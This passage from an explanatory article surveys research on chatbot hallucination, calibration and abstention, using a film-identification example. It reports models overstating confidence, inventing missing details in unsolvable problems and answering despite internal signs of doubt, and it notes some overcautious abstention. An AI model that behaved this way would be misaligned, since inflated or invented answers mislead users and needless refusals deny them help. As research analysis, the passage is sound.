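Some of the corrections must be lucky guesses. Told that the city that hosted the 1900 Olympics starts with "P", a model can guess Paris without having known the answer. The researchers therefore gave four of the models two cues for each question, the correct first token and an incorrect one. The incorrect token came from another question with the same type of answer, and the model had assigned the two tokens about the same probability. With Llama 3.1 8B, the correct cue changed 74% of the answers and the incorrect one changed 78%, so the model usually followed the cue whether or not it was correct.

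But the four models continued more confidently from the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would be 50%. So the models had some knowledge of the answer, though they may still have been guessing in many cases. The 40% to 50% is best read as an upper estimate of the share of errors that come from a failure at the first token.

Sampling gives further support. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B reason its way to an answer 16 times per question, without any cue. At least one of the 16 answers was right for 77% of the errors that the cue could correct, compared with 59% of all the model's errors. Some of these right answers will also be lucky guesses, since the model had 16 attempts at each question.

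Nobody can use the cue to improve a chatbot, because it comes from the correct answer. The obvious substitute is to try many possible first characters and keep the answer that the model continues most confidently. With Llama 3.1 8B, the candidates included a correct answer for two thirds of the questions, but the model was usually more confident when continuing its own wrong start. Sok and colleagues suggest that evidence for the right start will have to come from outside the model, such as from a search.

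First-token cueing only helps explain guesses caused by missing knowledge. In the beach request, the first token of "film B" would rule out other films, just as the clue about black and white would. If the model then answered B, that wouldn't show that it had failed to recall B before.

### Familiar names

Chatbots sometimes refuse to answer questions about things they don't know. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They built a simplified copy of the model whose parts correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how one concept leads to another. They then checked their findings by strengthening or weakening the same concepts in the real model. For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin",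 but when the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it wrote "Sacramento".

They also found a simple circuit that tracks what information the model has. The model refuses by default, according to a summary of the study on the website *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, and a signal for a known name suppresses the refusal. If that signal comes on by mistake, the model makes something up. A question about a minor film by a famous director might cause this, because the director's name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model has no plot to retrieve.

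Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. So the circuit exists in one model, but we can't tell from the study how many hallucinations it causes.

Earlier work found something similar in other models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two small Gemma 2 models about films, songs, cities and basketball players. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched the models' internal numbers for signals that were active for only one of the two groups. In the smaller model, one signal responded to the real film *12 Angry Men* and another to the invented *20 Angry Men*. The same signals separated known from unknown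 names in all four categories, and the researchers found similar signals in Llama 3.1 8B.

Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the smaller Gemma chatbot refuse nearly every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Removing it made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case the chatbot made up an answer about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The researchers also had to strengthen the signals a lot, so these experiments are better evidence of what the signals can do than of what they normally do. The researchers had found the signals in the pretrained model, which suggests post-training taught the chatbot to refuse by using a distinction the pretrained model already made.

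The questions in these experiments contain a name, but somebody describing a beach scene doesn't give one. The circuit could still affect what comes after the guess. Once a model has written the title of a well-known film, its context contains a familiar name, which could make it more likely to add details about the director and the plot. Neither group tested this.

A question can also lack information when the model recognises the name in it. Someone who asks who directed *Crash* could mean the 1996 film or the 2004 one. A model that recognises the name has no reason to refuse, but the name doesn't settle which film the user meant. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested models on names with more than one meaning. The models chose the correct meaning 85% of the time on average, and as little as 75% when the prompt gave little to go on. They tended to choose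 a preferred meaning even when they had knowledge of the others. This resembles what happens when a chatbot answers "film A", though the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

### Training that favours an answer

Training on human ratings can teach a model to sound confident. This would affect vague requests as much as questions about obscure films, because a definite title sounds better than a hedge in both cases. Many pages, including Helmholtz HZI's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, describe training on human feedback this way, but direct evidence is harder to find.

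The best-known evidence is a pair of GPT-4 charts that OpenAI published in 2023 and Kalai and colleagues reprint. They compare the probability that GPT-4 gave to each option in multiple-choice questions with how often that option was right. The two matched well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards. A more confident tone can't explain the change, since the answers were single letters. But the charts don't show which rewards caused it. The cause may have been human ratings, or grading that gives no credit for "I don't know", so the claim about raters is plausible but the charts don't test it.

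Post-training also reduces some errors. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on feedback made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google trained Gemma 2 on examples of refusing and reported that this made it more factual. The effect can depend on how long the training lasts. Gekhman and colleagues found that training a model on new facts first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it.

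### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

Reasoning models show in more detail how a model can detect that something is wrong with a question and still answer it. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models maths problems with no solution. Most were ordinary problems in which a necessary number, a definition or the question itself was missing or unclear. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved. The table shows how often they did so, and the effect of an intervention described below.

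| Model | Abstained on unsolvable problems | Abstained with the intervention | Right on solvable problems | Right with the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

In some failures, the model made up missing information. In a problem about buying an appliance, one model added a handling charge of $9.99 that the problem didn't mention. Kirichenko and colleagues had seen reasoning models make up missing context in the same way. In other cases, the model never reached an answer. One problem used an operation, ⊗, without defining it, and the model kept returning to the same sentence until it ran out of its 10,000 tokens.

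The researchers interrupted the reasoning at intervals and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that ran out of tokens, the model could correctly reply "I don't know" at at least one interruption. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers interrupted long chains of reasoning many times, giving the model many chances to reply that way. The models could also usually explain what was wrong with the problem when the researchers asked why it was unanswerable, but by asking that, the researchers revealed that something was wrong.

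The models' internal activations are better evidence. The researchers trained probes on them to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. The probes' accuracy rose as the models reasoned, and ended above 80% for most of the models. Pramono and colleagues found a comparable signal in a model given videos, though their probes varied more in quality.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the signal is too weak to stop the model from answering. When they interrupted the models, the probability of "I don't know" was lower in cases where the models later failed to abstain than in cases where they abstained. This evidence is a little circular, because failing to abstain mostly means giving "I don't know" a low probability.

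The intervention is a stronger test. The researchers monitored the internal signal during the reasoning and, when it indicated an unsolvable problem, prompted the model to consider abstaining. Abstention rose by 24 to 53 percentage points, and accuracy on solvable problems changed by less than three points. The signal therefore contained information that the models hadn't been using. The word "knowingly" in the paper's title is still stronger than the evidence supports, because a classifier can find a pattern in a model's internal numbers even if the model doesn't treat that pattern as a reason for doubt.

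These problems lack information, so the study is directly relevant to vague requests. A model's internal numbers might also contain a trace of the other films that fit the beach scene, even when the reply names only A. Such a trace would be harder to detect than a missing definition, and none of these studies tested for it.

### Checking a single guess

Someone who can use a chatbot but can't see its internal numbers can still narrow down why it guessed. They can first check what the model received, including whether an image arrived and which pages a search returned. The next steps work best with web search turned off and in a fresh conversation each time, because a model tends to defend or build on its earlier answer.

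The table uses the beach request. The tester knows the right film is B, and the chatbot has answered A. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole, so the last column is a judgement based on the studies above.

| Step | Result | What it points to | How surely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the clue that the film was in black and white | The answer changes to B | Missing information | Fairly surely |
| | The answer is still A | Missing knowledge of B, or a model that ignores the clue | Weakly, until the tester asks about B by name |
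| Ask the same question ten times | The titles vary | Real doubt, from either kind of gap | Surely for the doubt, not at all for its cause |
| | The title is always A | Overconfidence, or software that always picks the likeliest token | Weakly |
| Ask which other films fit | It names several real films with such a scene | Missing information that the model could have mentioned | Fairly surely, once somebody has checked the films |
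| | It names films without such a scene | Missing knowledge | Weakly, since the request itself invites invention |
| Say that "I can't tell from this" is an acceptable answer | It abstains, but still answers when it has both clues | Training or a prompt that favoured answering | Fairly surely |
| | It abstains in both cases | General caution, which says little about the first guess | Weakly |
| | It still answers A | Doubt that is absent, or too weak to change the answer | Weakly |

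If the extra clue doesn't help, the tester can ask what happens in film B without mentioning the beach. An accurate summary that includes the letter scene suggests the model had stored details of the film but failed to retrieve its title. A vague or invented summary suggests it never learned much about B. Asking "Is it B, the one with the letter on the beach?" is a poor test, because many models agree with a user's false description of a film. The tester can check for this by asking the same question about an invented title.

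If the question were asked ten times, a model that sampled from the correct probabilities in the invented example would answer A three or four times, B about twice and C about once, and would name other films the rest of the time. Ten answers of A would mean that the replies reflect much less doubt than the clue justifies. But most chatbots don't let users see or change how much randomness the software uses, so users can't be sure that training caused the pattern.

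Grok's users accidentally carried out part of this procedure when they tried longer clips of the sewer scene, which Grok identified correctly. Either the GIF didn't reach the model in a usable form, or the model received it but failed to recall the title. Asking Grok to describe the GIF in a new thread, without naming any film, could have helped show which had happened. A description of creatures in a sewer would have suggested that Grok couldn't recall the title, while another description of strobe lights would have suggested that the GIF hadn't arrived in a usable form.

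## Get a measure of confidence and check it

A chatbot that answers "film A" to the beach request ten times out of ten is probably overconfident, but we need a measure of its confidence to tell by how much. With one clue, a calibrated model would give film A a confidence of 36%. Researchers have four main ways to measure a model's confidence.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Ideal result for film A |
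|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a number | Any chatbot | A few tokens | The reply says 36% |
| Read the token probabilities | A service that reveals them | Almost none | The title has a probability of 0.36 |
| Sample several answers and compare them | Any chatbot that samples | About ten replies, plus the comparisons | About 36% of the answers are A |
| Train a probe | The model's internal numbers | Marked answers and training, then almost none | The probe's output is 0.36 |

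### Asking the model

The simplest way to get a measure of confidence is to ask in the prompt for a number between 0 and 100. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to state its confidence, and a year later Tian and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues just asked chatbots for theirs. But a stated "95%" may reflect how people in the training text talk about their answers more than how often the model is right.

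Making the model compare several candidates can help. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a prompt that asks for a list of answers plus "None of the above", with confidences that add up to 1. For the beach request, the ideal reply would give 36% to A, 18% to B, 11% to C and 35% to none of these. The last entry covers films that the model has forgotten or never learned.

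Kadavath and colleagues introduced a related method, P(True), in 2022. The software shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of "True" as the next token, so the model doesn't have to state a number. The method requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Token probabilities

The probability of a whole title is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a title has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.36.

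Longer titles have more factors and so tend to get lower products. A common correction is to take the geometric mean, here the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. That makes long and short titles easier to compare, but 0.71 is no longer an estimate of the chance that the title is right.

Another problem is that a model can word the same answer in several ways. "It's A", "The film is A" and "That sounds like A" are different strings of tokens, so the 36% is split among them. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that token probabilities mix doubt about how to phrase an answer with doubt about the answer itself.

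A developer can often correct probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. In 2017, Guo and colleagues described temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before converting them into probabilities. The developer chooses the constant that gives the best calibration on questions with known answers. With only two options, a constant of 4 would turn 99.9% into about 85%.

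### Repeated answers

Sampling avoids the problem of wording by grouping answers that mean the same thing. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. The software asks the model the same question about ten times, with some randomness. A second, smaller model then checks pairs of answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The spread of the groups gives the entropy:

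semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) × ln p(group)

The sum runs over all the groups, and p(group) is each group's share of the probability. The simplest version uses each group's share of the samples.

Suppose ten answers to the beach request name film A four times, film B twice and four other films once each. The entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 ln 0.1), or 1.61, the same as if five films were equally common. It would be 0 if all ten answers were the same and 2.30 if they were all different.

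The share of answers that name A, here 40%, gives a confidence in A. Entropy doesn't, because it measures uncertainty about the question as a whole. With only ten samples, the 40% is a rough estimate. If the true share is 36%, an estimate from ten samples is typically off by about 15 points.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the number of comparisons of meaning can grow with the square of the number of sampled answers. Checking every pair among ten answers in both directions takes 90 comparisons. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) proposes an estimate that takes less computation. It uses the highest token probabilities from the sampled answers instead of comparing the answers' meanings.

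### Probes

The earlier probes predicted whether a question was answerable. To measure confidence, researchers train a probe on questions with known answers to predict whether each of the model's answers is right. Kadavath and colleagues also tried a version of this in 2022. Later researchers trained probes to predict semantic entropy. These probes give much of the benefit of sampling several answers but need only a single pass through the model. They can be trained without answers marked right or wrong, but they also learn any errors in the semantic entropy measure.

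A probe may work poorly on questions unlike those it was trained on. One trained on trivia might give misleading confidence scores for questions about half-remembered films. Similarly, Pramono and colleagues' probes for unanswerable questions varied in quality from one dataset to another.

### Three ways to score confidence

Suppose a chatbot tries to identify 100 films. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 33 of them right. It gives the other 40 with 50% confidence and gets 16 right.

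Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by the size of each group. Answers are grouped by confidence, usually into ten bins. The chatbot gave 60% of its answers at 90% confidence and got 55% of those right, a gap of 35 points. It gave the other 40% at 50% confidence and got 40% of those right, a gap of 10 points. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.25.

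The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, while any answer at 50% adds 0.25. The score is (33 × 0.01 + 27 × 0.81 + 40 × 0.25) ÷ 100 = 0.322. The 27 confident mistakes account for more than two thirds of the score.

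AUROC, used earlier to score probes, is here the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. Pairing each of the 49 right answers with each of the 51 wrong ones gives 2,499 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 33 × 24 = 792 of them, and 1,275 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (792 + 637.5) ÷ 2,499 = 0.57, not much better than chance.

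The table compares these scores with two other ways of labelling the same 100 answers.

| Confidence given | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for 60 answers, 50% for 40 | 0.25 | 0.322 | 0.57 |
| 49% for every answer | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 55% for the same 60, 40% for the same 40 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.57 |

A constant confidence of 49% is perfectly calibrated, because 49 of the 100 answers are right, and it has a better Brier score than the chatbot's own figures. But it can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. With an answer threshold of 0.5, a chatbot that relied on it would decline every request and score 0. A chatbot that used the labels in the last row would answer 60 requests, get 33 right and 27 wrong, and score 6.

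The last row also shows that relabelling can fix bad calibration if you have enough marked answers. This can't fix a low AUROC, because the chatbot has already put too many wrong answers in the high group.

A low calibration error can also hide opposite mistakes that cancel out. If a chatbot states 90% confidence in every answer and is right about all the famous films and 80% of an equal number of obscure ones, its calibration error is zero. Yet it is underconfident about the famous films and overconfident about the obscure ones, where a user is most likely to need a warning.

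### How the methods compare

Wang and Zhang tested methods that need only a chatbot's replies. They ran four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, on 500 questions from each of several datasets. The table shows the results averaged over the three datasets with open-ended questions.

| Method | Samples per question | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a stated confidence | 1 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
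| Several candidates plus "None of the above" | 1 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| One answer with a stated confidence, averaged | 5 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Several candidates plus "None of the above", averaged | 5 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.76 | 0.16 |

Asking the model once to list candidate answers did about as well as semantic entropy with a fraction of the computation. However, the researchers calculated semantic entropy from only five samples, and its calibration figure depends on how they converted entropy into a confidence. Asking the model for its confidence five times and averaging the results did better than either method.

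Results vary widely around the averages. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Qwen3-30B got 35% right with a calibration error of 0.58, so its average stated confidence must have been around 93%. Listing candidates lowered the error to 0.37, which is still bad. On an easier dataset, GPT-5-mini got about 96% right with a calibration error of only 0.01. Averaging over five samples raised that error to 0.11, probably because a few samples that disagreed lowered the confidence in answers that were nearly always right.

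Wang and Zhang found that combinations of methods did especially well. One of the best, DiNCo, checks whether a model is also confident in alternative answers. Suppose a model gives A 80%, B 70% and C 50% when it rates them separately. These add up to 200%, but only one can be the film the user wants, so DiNCo would scale A down to about 40%. It then averages the result with the agreement among sampled answers. This suits the beach request, where A looks convincing until the model rates the other films too.

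Stated confidence did much worse in a comparison of 12 vision-language models. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 80.7% of the usable replies gave the maximum confidence, whether or not the answer was right. The average AUROC was 0.60 for stated confidence and 0.71 for P(True). A refinement of semantic entropy that allows for degrees of similarity between answers was the best method for 11 of the 12 models. The entropy at the most uncertain token takes much less computation and scored only 0.04 to 0.09 lower. That fits the finding by Sok and colleagues that much of the uncertainty is at one early token.

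Some of the models in that comparison are small and old, which may explain part of the difference from Wang and Zhang's results. Wang and Zhang also had their models reason before giving a confidence. Asking only for a percentage seems to be the least reliable option, and asking for alternatives or repeating the question makes the stated confidence more reliable.

### Confidence in recognising pictures

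Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, tested stated confidence on a task closer to naming a film from a frame. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,500 pairs of images and questions about things such as landmarks, animals, products and entertainment. A general answer counts as wrong, such as "dog" for a picture of a Bichon Frise. To measure calibration, the researchers asked each model for its best guess and a confidence from 0 to 100.

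Gemini 3 Pro said it was at least 95% confident in over 85% of cases. Its average confidence must therefore have been above 80%, but it named only 47.4% of the pictures correctly in the main test. Moonshot's own Kimi K2.5 had the lowest calibration error, at 37.9%, with an accuracy of 46.3%. GPT-5.1 was the only model to make real use of low confidence figures, though its calibration error was slightly higher than Kimi's.

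The researchers removed images that didn't show enough to identify a single thing with certainty, and people rechecked the hardest images. The errors should therefore mostly come from missing knowledge or poor recognition rather than from too little information in the image. A model that gives 95% confidence to its answer about a picture it can't recognize is overconfident, even though the picture is clear.

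The way Zhou and colleagues chose the images probably makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. They discarded every image that all five of their trial models had identified, and some of the other easy ones. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and gets 95 right. Discarding 60 of the right answers as too easy would leave 35 right out of 40, or 87.5%, and the model would appear overconfident. Lowering its accuracy to 47% would require discarding about 90 of the 95, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

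The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and their makers have since released newer ones. The results still show why a user shouldn't trust a stated confidence of 95% without knowing how often that model is right when it gives that figure.

### What agreement and disagreement can hide

Asking a model the same question repeatedly measures how much its answers vary, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The model that has never learned of film B, for example, chooses between A and C after both clues and gives A a probability of 62.5%, when the correct figure is 8%. Ten samples from it might contain A six times and C four times, for a semantic entropy of 0.67. Ten samples from a model with the correct probabilities might contain B seven times, A once and two other films once each, for an entropy of 0.94. The lower entropy makes the model that can't name the right film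 appear more confident than the one that usually does.

Taking more samples from the same model wouldn't reveal the mistake. Rewording the question might, but in Wang and Zhang's tests the methods that did this were no better than ordinary sampling. A second model that has learned about B could help more. Wang and Zhang cite Xue and colleagues, who compared a model's answer with another model's and found that even a weaker second model added useful information. But both models may have been trained on a great deal of text about a popular film A and almost none about B.

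Disagreement is also ambiguous. The entropy of 1.61 for the beach request could reflect missing information (aleatoric uncertainty) or missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* says that token probabilities alone can't separate the two.

One way to tell an ambiguous request from ignorance is to compare several models. If three models each give films A, B and C a third of the probability, they agree that the request could mean any of the three. If one model instead gives all its probability to A, another to B and the last to C, at least two of them are wrong, so the problem is ignorance. Averaging the three models hides this difference, because in both cases each film gets a third of the probability and the entropy is 1.10.

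Calculating each model's entropy separately distinguishes the two cases. In the first, every model has an entropy of 1.10, so subtracting their average from the total leaves 0. In the second, every model has an entropy of 0, so the subtraction leaves 1.10, which measures how much the models disagree. Wang and Zhang describe a method called MUSE that uses disagreement between models to estimate epistemic doubt.

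This method also fails when the models lack the same knowledge. If none of the three has learned of B, they may all agree on A, so low disagreement doesn't prove that they know the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* cites a related finding by Kirsch (2024) that measured epistemic uncertainty can collapse in large models.

The results above provide little evidence about how well these methods work for vague requests, because Wang and Zhang marked each answer against a reference and Moonshot excluded ambiguous pictures. For a single request, a more direct test is to add a distinguishing clue, as in the procedure for checking a guess.

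### Whether confidence drives abstention

The confidence that researchers extract from a model may not affect what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence affects the decision to abstain in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with four options and used 1,000 questions for the main experiments. The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek-V3 model and Qwen3-Next 80B.

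In the first phase, the models had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded two measures of confidence. One was the token probability of the chosen option, which they corrected by temperature scaling on a separate set of 1,000 questions. For the other, they showed the model its answer and asked it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

| Model | Stated confidence: calibration error | Stated confidence: AUROC | Corrected token probability: calibration error | Corrected token probability: AUROC |
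|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.546 | 0.037 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek | 0.159 | 0.559 | 0.107 | 0.681 |
| Qwen | 0.187 | 0.604 | 0.079 | 0.703 |
| Gemma | 0.241 | 0.533 | 0.033 | 0.631 |

Token probabilities were better on both measures, but their good calibration came from the correction. Before it, their errors ranged from 0.24 to 0.39. When the researchers also corrected stated confidence, GPT-4o's error fell to 0.001 while its AUROC stayed at 0.546. That is close to the constant 49% in the invented example, with almost perfect calibration and little ability to pick out the wrong answers. (The main text gives an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's token probabilities. The table uses the lower figure because it comes from the 1,000 test questions.)

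In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. Confidence from the first phase predicted which questions GPT-4o would skip. A ten-point rise in confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, but much of the variation remained unexplained.

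GPT-4o's abstentions weren't especially well chosen. Its right answers fell from 637 to 300 and its wrong answers from 363 to 134, so it avoided 229 errors but lost 337 right answers. Under the scoring rule from earlier, that raises the score only if the answer threshold is above about 0.6. The prompt encouraged this caution. It warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

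The third phase tested whether confidence affects abstention in Gemma, whose internal numbers are open to researchers. Kumaran and colleagues took the average difference between Gemma's internal numbers on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. They then used steering, the technique that Pramono and colleagues applied to unanswerable videos, to add or subtract this difference on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence.

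The experiment shows that something inside the model controls abstention, but it is less clear that this is confidence. To select the 25 questions for each group, the researchers compared the probability of the best answer with the probability of the abstention option. The difference they added may therefore reflect a tendency to choose the abstention option as well as doubt about the other four.

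Their estimate that 67% of the effect passed through confidence has a similar problem. They measured the change in confidence partly by the probability of the fifth option, and Gemma abstains exactly when that option has the highest probability, so the supposed cause and the result are nearly the same thing. The evidence from the second phase has less of this problem because the researchers measured confidence before the models had a fifth option, but it shows only a correlation.

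Steering also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when it abstained on two thirds of the questions, and 53.7% when it abstained on hardly any. A probe on its internal numbers just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. So the model was using a signal of doubt that only weakly predicted whether its answers were right.

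Stated confidence was worse than token probability at identifying right answers, but it helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for token probability. They conclude that both measures partly reflect a richer internal state. The probes on Gemma support this, since the model's internal numbers predicted each measure well beyond what the other measure could explain.

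In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain below a stated confidence and varied that threshold from 0 to 100%. This is close to the behavioral calibration that Kalai and colleagues want tests to measure. Abstention rose with the threshold, but not always by the right amount. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it should have started abstaining at a threshold of 80%, but it was already abstaining half the time at 46%. Qwen reached that point at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%. The original prompt had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

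The study helps explain why models that show signs of doubt in other experiments still answer. The models in this study had an explicit option to abstain, and their doubt affected whether they chose it. But they had to respond at once, without reasoning, and the options for every question included the right answer. Someone trying to identify a film from a scene with a letter on a beach gives the model no such list, and none of the study's experiments tested whether a model's confidence would fall because too many films fit.

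## Choose between answering, listing candidates, asking and declining

A chatbot that correctly gives film A a 36% chance still has to choose a reply. It can name A, list several films, ask for another detail, or say that it can't tell. The best choice depends on how bad a wrong answer, a refusal and a delay would each be for the person asking.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

Let W be the cost of a wrong answer and R the cost of getting no answer, both measured against getting the right one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p) × W on average, and declining costs R. Answering is cheaper when p is above

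t = 1 − R/W

This is the answer threshold from the penalty rule, now worked out from the costs.

In a pub quiz about films, a wrong title and a blank both score nothing, so R equals W, t is 0, and any guess is worth writing down. The threshold is higher for someone at home trying to remember the film with the letter on the beach. If a refusal leaves them with five minutes of searching, and a wrong title adds a minute spent on a trailer before the same search, then t is 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17. Film A, at 36%, is well worth mentioning.

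A third person asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together. If the chatbot declines, they spend 20 minutes reaching a pharmacist. If it wrongly says yes, they may end up in hospital, which we might count as 2,000 minutes. The threshold is then 0.99. These figures are invented, but we don't need precise ones to see that the medical question calls for far more confidence than the film question.

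A single threshold t for all medical questions would be too crude, though. If the person can't reach a pharmacist or doctor, a refusal does them more harm, so t falls. A wrong "yes" can also poison somebody, while a wrong "no" may only delay a dose, so "no" needs less confidence than "yes".

The table uses the same minutes to compare all the replies to the one-clue beach request. It assumes that the user spends a minute on each wrong title, recognises the right one immediately, and searches for five minutes if none is right.

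| Reply | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Decline | 5.0 minutes |
| Name A | 3.8 minutes |
| List A, B and C | 3.2 minutes |
| Ask whether it was black and white, then name the likeliest film | 3.0 minutes, plus the delay |
| Ask the same question, then give the best list | 2.8 minutes, plus the delay |

Declining is the worst choice here, and asking before giving a list is the best if the exchange takes less than about 27 seconds. If the consequences were the same as in the medical question, declining would be far better than answering with 36% confidence.

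When a prompt doesn't say how to weigh a wrong answer against asking or deferring, a model has to set its own threshold for answering, and models differ a lot. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) showed three models 50 synthetic medical cases, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence. The models could diagnose, ask for one more piece of evidence, or hand the case to a clinician. The prompt gave only the evidence and the definitions of the three actions. At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 combinations of case and evidence level.

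Given all the evidence in the record, Gemini 3.7 Flash diagnosed 92% of the cases, while Qwen 3.8 asked for more information in 50%. The prompt hadn't told Qwen that the record contained nothing more, and a doctor might also have wanted another test. Still, a model that asks this often would tire its users, and we can't tell from Qwen's behaviour whether it was less sure than Gemini or just more cautious.

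Yang and Wu also tested Qwen with only two choices, to diagnose or abstain. Adding the option to ask prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some right ones, so it didn't improve the model's decisions overall.

### Listing candidates

The threshold also determines how long a list should be. Another title is worth adding if its chance of being right, given that all the earlier titles are wrong, is above t. If A and B are wrong, C has a 24% chance, which is above 0.17, so C belongs on the list. The remaining 35% is spread over many films, none of which is likely enough to be worth a minute. A short phrase such as "or a film I haven't thought of" can cover them.

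A list helps only if the user can pick out the right item. Someone looking for a film will probably recognize it from the poster, but a patient given three possible doses can't tell from the list which one is safe.

A developer may also want a guarantee of how often the list contains the right answer. Conformal prediction can provide one without assuming that the model's confidence is calibrated. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the standard procedure, which works like this for an invented collection of 99 past film requests with known answers, if the developer accepts a miss rate of 20%:

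1. Give each past request a score, for example 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right film. A high score means that the model thought the right film unlikely.
2. Sort the scores and find the cut-off. With n past requests and a permitted miss rate of α, it is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), here 0.8 × 100, so the 80th smallest. Suppose that this score is 0.90.
3. For a new request, list every film whose score would be no higher than 0.90, which means every film with a probability of at least 10%.

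For the beach request with one clue, the list is A, B and C. With both clues, the list is only B, because A has fallen to 8%.

The procedure works because, if the new request comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest 80, in which case the right film is on the list.

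In multiple-choice tests, *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found that weaker models needed longer lists of candidates to reach the same coverage, which is the share of lists that contain the correct answer. The lists also grew as the required coverage rose.

The 80% is an average over all requests and may not hold for a particular one. In the beach example, the list of A, B and C contains the right film only 65% of the time, and the list with B alone 72% of the time. Lists for other requests must contain the right film more than 80% of the time to bring the average up to 80%. A chatbot that told this user "I'm 80% sure it's one of these three" would be misusing the guarantee.

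The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, meaning that the old and new requests could swap places without changing the statistics. A developer who calibrated the list only on solved requests from a film forum would break this assumption. People also send chatbots requests that nobody could solve, and the true miss rate on those would be higher.

A program can score every option in a multiple-choice test, but it can't score every possible title and wording in response to a film request. Developers therefore sample a limited number of answers, group them by meaning, and choose the list from those groups, as *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) describes. If the right film isn't among the samples, it can't appear on the list, whatever cut-off the developers use.

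If a model gives film C its correct probability of 11%, ten samples will include C at least once about 68% of the time. If the model has never learned of the right film, more samples won't help. When the samples contain the right answer for 70% of requests, no list drawn from them can be right more than 70% of the time. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls this limit the matchability ceiling.

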